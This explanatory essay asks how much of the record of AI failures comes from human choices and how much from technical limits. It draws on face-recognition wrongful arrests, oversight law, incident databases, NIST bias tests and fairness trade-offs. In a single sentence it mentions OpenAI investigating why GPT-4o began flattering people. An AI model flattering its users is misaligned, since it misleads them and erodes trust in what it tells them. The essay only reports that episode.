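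The sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, has said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer brought him a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Yet one of his deputies made a similar mistake. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reported in September on a 38-year-old man, called "Nick" in the coverage. He lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court order temporarily separated him from his daughter.

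Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* that the deputy relied on AI instead of fully investigating when she arrested Nick for soliciting a child online. The local prosecutor's office didn't add her to its list of officers whose testimony is in doubt because, it said, the list is generally for dishonesty, not mistakes. The distinction is sensible, and Webster-Bass agrees that the deputy wasn't dishonest, but it means that an officer risks less by trusting a bad match than by lying. Dillon's lawyers say the department later promoted the lead investigator in his case.

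Taxpayers often pay for such mistakes. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

CBS News counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. This count can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police have run, or how many wrongly arrested people never learned that software had identified them. A lawyer who worked on the Williams and Dillon cases told Action News Jax that nearly all the known victims are Black. He attributed this partly to poor pictures of darker-skinned people in low light. Differences in software accuracy and in whom the police search for could also produce that pattern, and a dozen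 or so cases are too few to distinguish the three explanations.

### When two checks are really one

Police usually describe a match as passing through several checks. Each check adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the one before it.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both accept a false match 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the second always defers to the first, two reviews are no better than one and 10% get through. More generally, if the second reviewer defers with probability *d* and otherwise checks independently, the share that gets through is:

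0.1 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.1)

Even when the first reviewer's answer is hidden, so that *d* is zero, the two reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, because some strangers look similar enough to fool most reviewers. Suppose one false match in ten is a close look-alike whom each reviewer accepts 82% of the time, and each accepts other false matches 2% of the time. Each reviewer accepts 10% of all false matches, but both accept 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 6.8%.

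| Second reviewer | False matches that pass both reviews |
|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 1% |
| Defers half the time | 5.5% |
| Never sees the first answer, but the same look-alikes fool both | 6.8% |
| Always defers | 10% |

A line-up that follows a face search is a weak check on the software's match. An ordinary line-up tests whether the witness's memory agrees with evidence that came from somewhere else. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because the software found that he looks like the culprit, and the other people are there because somebody thought they looked roughly similar. A witness with an honest but imperfect memory will tend to pick the closest face, which is the one the software found.

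A second witness adds less evidence when the suspect's resemblance to the culprit can mislead both witnesses. If the suspect is innocent and both witnesses guess at random among six photographs, both will pick him about 3% of the time. But if his resemblance to the culprit makes each of them 60% likely to pick him, both will do so 36% of the time. So the two identifications of Dillon are weaker evidence than they appear, even if the police ran the line-up perfectly.

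Detroit changed its rules to deal with this. Under its settlement with Williams, police may not put someone in a line-up solely because of a face search, and need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Checking an alibi, for example with phone location records, is a much better second check than looking at the face again, because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

### The Kentucky ruling

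American courts are starting to decide how much checking the law requires. Judge S. Chad Meredith let the Kentucky cheque-fraud suit proceed on 6 November 2026, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

According to ID Tech, the judge also refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally unless they violated a clearly established right. The detective had argued that the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, hadn't shown such a violation. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether he did what Osorio alleges.

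If other courts follow the ruling, detectives would have a personal reason to check a match, which most of the policies described here don't give them. But this is one trial judge's decision, and other judges are free to disagree. The ruling also doesn't define corroboration, so a department could comply by running a line-up after every match, which wouldn't have prevented Dillon's arrest. The ruling will prevent more false arrests if courts require evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

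The emphasis on the warrant application is probably the more useful part. A judge who signs a warrant is another checker, and can't assess a face match without knowing that there was one, how bad the picture was and what else the police looked into.

### What British inspectors found

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in November 2026 on how well British forces check their face matches. It found that in some cases officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checks, according to CaraComp. Forces also didn't always record their face searches, and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

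The missing records may matter most, because without them a person who becomes a suspect can't find out why, and a force can't count how many false matches its reviewers accepted. The inspectors found over-reliance "in some cases" but gave no rate. About 215,000 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one face, so if reviewers wrongly accepted even one in a thousand of those results, over 200 people would be affected.

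The data protection regulator had reached similar conclusions in August. Its audits found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, and it told forces to improve staff training and make sure people understood their roles. These are reasonable requests, but forces shouldn't assume that training will fix the problem, because the trained doctors in Pakistan also followed bad advice.

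### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union has turned the human check into a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in policing, hiring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
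- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or override the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, nobody may act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Checking separately reduces the risk that one person defers to the other, but both can still be fooled by a look-alike. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate, although mistakes by these authorities can lead to someone being detained.

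Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, predictions of the duty's practical effect are mostly guesswork.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He reviewed 41 policies that call for it and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies then give governments an excuse to use faulty software, since a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of whoever chose the software.

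The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had every power on the EU's list that is relevant to handling a wrong suggestion, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Telling people to stay aware of automation bias is among the weakest remedies available. Requiring a company to name an overseer gives it somebody to blame but doesn't necessarily prevent errors.

But the duty does more than move blame, because a checker who notices an error can't act on it without the power to override the system. Article 14 also puts the obligation on developers first, so a regulator could hold a company responsible for a design that makes errors hard to notice, such as a video player that hides the cancellation of an alert. The strength of the duty depends on what "effectively" comes to mean. Green is right if it means that a trained person sits in front of a screen, but if it means that the person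 catches errors, somebody will have to measure how many they catch.

Green proposes something close to that second reading. An agency that wants to rely on human oversight would first have to present evidence that the oversight works. This could be fairly cheap for face searches. A police force could slip known false matches into its reviewers' normal work, as airports do with fake images of weapons in bags, and count how many they accept. With 100 planted matches, a reviewer who accepts ten probably has a true miss rate between 5% and 18%. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough for a force to judge whether it has a real safeguard. Showing the same planted matches separately to a second reviewer would also reveal whether the two make the same mistakes.

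## How much of the failure record is human, and how much technical

A single case can show that a human choice caused a failure, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers have gone through large collections of AI incidents and tried to label their causes.

### Counting mismatches

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) concluded that 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or about 83%, happened because the AI system's traits differed from the ones workers wanted. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories, which held 1,256 incidents up to November 2025. The language model GPT-5 picked out the 286 that had happened at work, and 214 of those involved job tasks that the researchers had asked workers about.

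The traits come in 12 opposing pairs, such as imaginative or practical, fast or explainable, and basic or precise. For tasks they knew well, 202 workers chose which trait in each pair an AI system should have. GPT-5 then read the news reports and answered two questions about each trait, for example whether the system was too imaginative and whether the incident would still have happened if it had been practical. Being too imaginative counted as a cause if the first answer was yes, the second was no, and workers had preferred a practical system.

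This resembles the test of changing one choice while holding the technology fixed, but it compares each system with a better one whether or not anyone could have built the better one. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. The instructions given to GPT-5 described basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect", which could fit almost any system that makes mistakes. In many of the legal incidents, a chatbot had invented court cases. That counts as a mismatch even if no more reliable chatbot existed at the time.

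With 12 pairs, it is also easy to find at least one mismatch. If each pair independently had a 10% chance of fitting an incident, about 72% of incidents (1 − 0.9¹²) would have at least one.

A harm can have several necessary causes, so the 83% does not leave only 17% for technical causes. Most of these incidents would not have happened if the software had made no mistake, so almost all of them could also be counted as technical.

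Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's trait judgments for 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them (a kappa of 0.90). But they had already seen the model's answers, which may have influenced them, as wrong advice influenced the radiologists reading mammograms. For the simpler question of whether an incident had happened at work, the researchers labelled the reports themselves, and their agreement with the model was only 0.66. It rose to 0.85 after they rewrote the instructions, but they measured this on the same 100 incidents they had used to find the problems.

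### Which developers?

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. They asked 197 developers the same questions about traits. If, for example, workers wanted a practical system for a task and developers preferred an imaginative one, the researchers held the developers responsible when an imaginative system caused an incident. Their counts, 293 out of 378, give 77.5% rather than 74%.

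The surveyed developers were American engineers with AI experience who hadn't built the systems in the incidents. Their answers show what such engineers tend to prefer, not what anyone at a particular company decided. Even the preferences of the engineers who did build the systems could mislead, since an engineer who wants a precise system may still release an imprecise one to meet a deadline.

The researchers also read about a tenth of the incidents closely, which gave them better evidence. Amazon used software to dismiss Flex delivery drivers, mainly for being late, with little human review. The software penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic or bad weather. An engineer told a reporter that people inside the company thought the programme's benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". This is direct evidence of a trade-off, which a survey of other engineers could not provide.

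### What the databases leave out

Other ways of coding causes haven't produced a better number. The AI Incident Database includes one scheme that labels technical causes, such as skewed data, as "known" or "potential". Another records whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

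*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared 874 incidents with the concerns of developers who build on existing models. Its interviews with 16 developers and survey of 86 practitioners suggest that developers generally know how AI can fail, but often do too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. This makes human causes more plausible but doesn't establish what caused any particular incident.

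The reports often don't contain enough information to identify a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that contributing to incident databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as a system's activity logs. Even OpenAI, which had all its own records, could give only an early assessment of why GPT-4o had started flattering people.

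The choice of incidents is a more serious problem. Suppose a gun detector raises 1,000 false alarms, staff cancel 995 of them, and the other five lead to police stops that reach the news. Staff failed to stop the alarm in all five cases, so a database built from news stories would show a human failure in 100% of them, even though the software made 1,000 mistakes and the staff made five.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The software that used medical costs to choose patients affected many people without producing an event for reporters to cover. Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI. Even counts of dramatic failures differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the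 United States as of March 2026, while CBS News reports more than a dozen.

### Same photographs, different vendors

Tests that give many companies' products the same task provide much better evidence, because one product's results show what another could have achieved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs such tests on face recognition, using photographs it keeps secret from developers.

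NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a database of about 350,000 people photographed at borders. NIST searches it with clearer photographs of about 650,000 people, some of whom are in the database. They come from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database return a false match. It then measures the other groups' false match rates at that threshold.

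The raw false positive rates depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database. It contains 27,994 East European women but only 10,675 West African women, so a West African woman has fewer chances to be mistaken for someone of the same group. NIST corrects for this by dividing each group's rate by the number of its members there. If the raw rate for West African women is 19 times the rate for East European women, for example, the corrected rate is 19 × 27,994/10,675, or about 50 times as high.

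After this correction, one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 4 times as often as East European women. For another algorithm, the ratio was about 60 to 1.

The people, photographs and method of setting the threshold were the same, so most of the larger gap can't be an unavoidable limit of face recognition. NIST blames such gaps on training data that isn't diverse enough and on developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positives. The gaps can appear even when the photographs are sharp and well lit.

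The correction assumes that an algorithm compares the search photograph with each stored photograph separately, which some algorithms don't do. If the better algorithm is newer, part of the difference may be due to technical progress. A small gap doesn't make a product good, because an algorithm that misidentified everyone equally often would have no gap. The comparison also can't show why a vendor chose its training data, so it is evidence of a human cause but not of prejudice.

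In 2019 NIST reported that the false positive rates of face recognition algorithms often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on NIST's collection of 18.27 million images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Some algorithms from Asian developers didn't have the usual large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the gap depended on whose faces the developers used for training.

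Some developers have reduced their gaps since then, but even leading algorithms generally still make more false matches for African and Asian faces, women, the old and the very young. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is avoidable. The retest of the *Gender Shades* products and the British police's replacement software also suggest that much of the original problem was avoidable.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

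Some differences between groups would remain even if every vendor did its best. Suppose a system screens two groups for a disease that is more common in one of them. We might want an alarm to be equally reliable in both groups, healthy people in both to have the same chance of a false alarm, and sick people in both to have the same chance of being missed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect system generally can't meet all three conditions.

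Let *p* be the share of a group that has the disease, *v* the share of alarms that are correct, and *m* the share of sick people the system misses. Among *n* people, it raises *np*(1 − *m*) correct alarms. For every correct alarm there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the number of false alarms by the *n*(1 − *p*) healthy people gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

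If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false alarms or finds none of the sick people. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with the system finding 75% of the sick people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 400 | 200 |
| Sick people found | 300 | 150 |
| False alarms if 75% of alarms are correct in each group | 100 (16.7% of healthy people) | 50 (6.3% of healthy people) |
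| False alarms if 10% of healthy people get one in each group | 60 (83% of alarms correct) | 80 (65% of alarms correct) |

More data about these people would not remove the conflict for an imperfect system, so the conflict is a technical limit. Chouldechova was writing during a dispute about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in which the two sides could both be right. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the vendor replied that a high score meant much the same for Black and white defendants.

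People still have to choose which kind of equality matters most and how to measure *p*. Recorded arrests, for instance, may overstate how much crime one group commits. With a more accurate system, people give up less when they choose one kind of equality over another. If 98% of alarms were correct and the system missed only 2% of sick people, the false positive rates in the example would be 1.3% and 0.5%.

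The conflict doesn't excuse the vendor with the 60-fold gap, because both vendors' algorithms searched for the same people.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also do equally well on a test and behave differently afterwards. Suppose that every scratch in a factory's training and test images is bright and also casts a shadow. A detector might use this score, where brightness and shadow are each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

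score = *w* × brightness + (1 − *w*) × shadow

Any value of *w* between 0 and 1 gives a perfect result, because the two features always appear together. Then the factory installs a lamp that removes the shadows, and the score for a scratch falls from 1 to *w*. With a threshold of 0.5, a model with *w* = 0.8 still finds every scratch, but one with *w* = 0.3 misses them all.

Researchers call a problem underspecified when the training data doesn't determine which of many equally good models the developer will get. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the random steps in training. Their eye-disease models did about equally well on an ordinary test, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the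 training data.

It makes little sense to blame the engineer for the seed. A different seed might have avoided the error, but the ordinary test results could not have shown which one to choose. The engineer could choose whether to test several models under conditions that might arise in use. If the factory already owned the new lamp, skipping that test was a human cause. If nobody could have foreseen the change, the failure is better described as a technical limit.

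### Dark skin and too little light

Some errors also start when the picture is taken, before any software analyzes it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists inadequate lighting and under-exposure of dark-skinned people among the causes of false negatives.

Part of the failure record comes from physics. The number of photons, or light particles, that reach a camera varies by chance. If a point in the picture receives *N* photons on average, the typical variation is √*N*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is *N*/√*N* = √*N*. Under the same light and camera settings, a face that reflects a quarter as much light therefore gives a picture with half the signal-to-noise ratio, for example 10 instead of 20 when the average falls from 400 photons to 100.

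Software can brighten a shop's dark security footage, but it can't recover detail that the camera didn't capture. For a detective who has only the recording, a blurred face is a technical limit. It may also be a human failure, because the shop owner could often have added a lamp or adjusted the exposure. But better lighting isn't always possible, and a longer exposure blurs people who move.

Poor light explains false positives less well. NIST finds large gaps in false positive rates between demographic groups even with well-lit portraits, and says that bad photographs can widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm.

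### What current models still misread

Perception was the largest source of mistakes by general-purpose AI models in two recent tests, even though these models can now answer difficult questions about pictures. It accounted for 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), and for 57.1% of failures in *TuringSpace* (2026), which gives models interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Misjudged depth was the leading cause for every model. Seeing the results of their actions didn't reliably help the models, because they often misread those too.

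These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often models fail. If a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors, perception errors make up 50% of the total. If its reasoning errors then fall to 25, perception errors make up about 67%, even though there are still 50 of them.

Errors that every model makes are better evidence of a technical limit, for the same reason that differences between vendors are evidence of a choice. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) in each of three attempts. For counting questions, the share was 61.8%. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. Some of the 461 questions may also have wrong answers in the scoring key, which was the main problem with the ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

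Models aren't worse than people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about which objects lay within a set distance, while people correctly answered 71.3%, though the two didn't answer exactly the same questions. A model can also misread a picture because its developers chose poor training data, so a perception error isn't always a technical limit. The results show only that even rich companies with strong reasons to fix some errors may not yet have a way to do so.

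### Where an inquiry should stop

Accident researchers raise the different objection that "human error" is often a poor explanation even when a person plainly made a mistake. Reason (2000), in *Human error: models and management*, distinguishes operators' slips from "latent conditions", which designers and managers create and which may do no harm for years. Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, treats an operator's error as the start of an inquiry into why the action made sense to that person at the time.

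Aviation investigators use a scheme that makes it harder to stop too early. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, the scheme sorts causes into four levels. The Uber crash in Tempe had causes that fit all of them:

- Unsafe acts: the operator watched a television show.
- Preconditions: she was alone, with a dull job that rarely required her to do anything.
- Unsafe supervision: supervisors seldom looked at the recordings of operators.
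- Organisational influences: the self-driving division had no safety department.

An investigator who stopped at the first line would recommend firing the operator, and the next operator would have the same dull job.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why inquiries may stop at the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Prosecutors charged the Uber operator and not Uber, which fits her argument, although the operator was watching a show.

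This criticism applies to careless versions of the claim that AI failures have human causes. The wider version, which includes money, schedules and institutional habits, is close to what Reason and Dekker recommend. But blaming "management" can be as lazy as blaming "the operator". After an accident, anyone can find an earlier decision that looks foolish in hindsight, and then another before it. A decision is worth calling a cause only if a specific alternative was available and would probably have prevented the harm.

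### If everything is a choice

Attributing every AI failure to human choice would not explain any of them, because people choose every part of a machine, including the parts that work.

However, the answer to the fixed-technology test can be "no". *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows, for example, that identical twins can get very high similarity scores, so a police search may return the wrong twin even with the best software and a sharp photograph. Changing the vendor or the training data probably wouldn't help. Similarly, no setting removes the conflict between fairness measures. By contrast, when researchers trained a network on patients' reported knee pain instead of radiologists' grades, much more of the unexplained racial gap in pain disappeared.

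As software improves, a failure that was once a technical limit can become the result of a human choice, such as continuing to use an old algorithm. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 matched them strongly.

The difficult word in the test is "available", because almost anything is available to someone with enough money. Suppose a police force gets 100 false matches a year, and makes these changes one after another (the numbers are invented):

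| Change | False matches removed | Total removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | 40 | 40 |
| Buy newer software | 35 | 75 |
| Replace every camera in the city | 15 | 90 |

The human share of the failures is 40%, 75% or 90%, depending on how much one thinks the force should have spent. If it is 90%, the remaining 10% might be failures involving twins or pictures that no camera could have improved.
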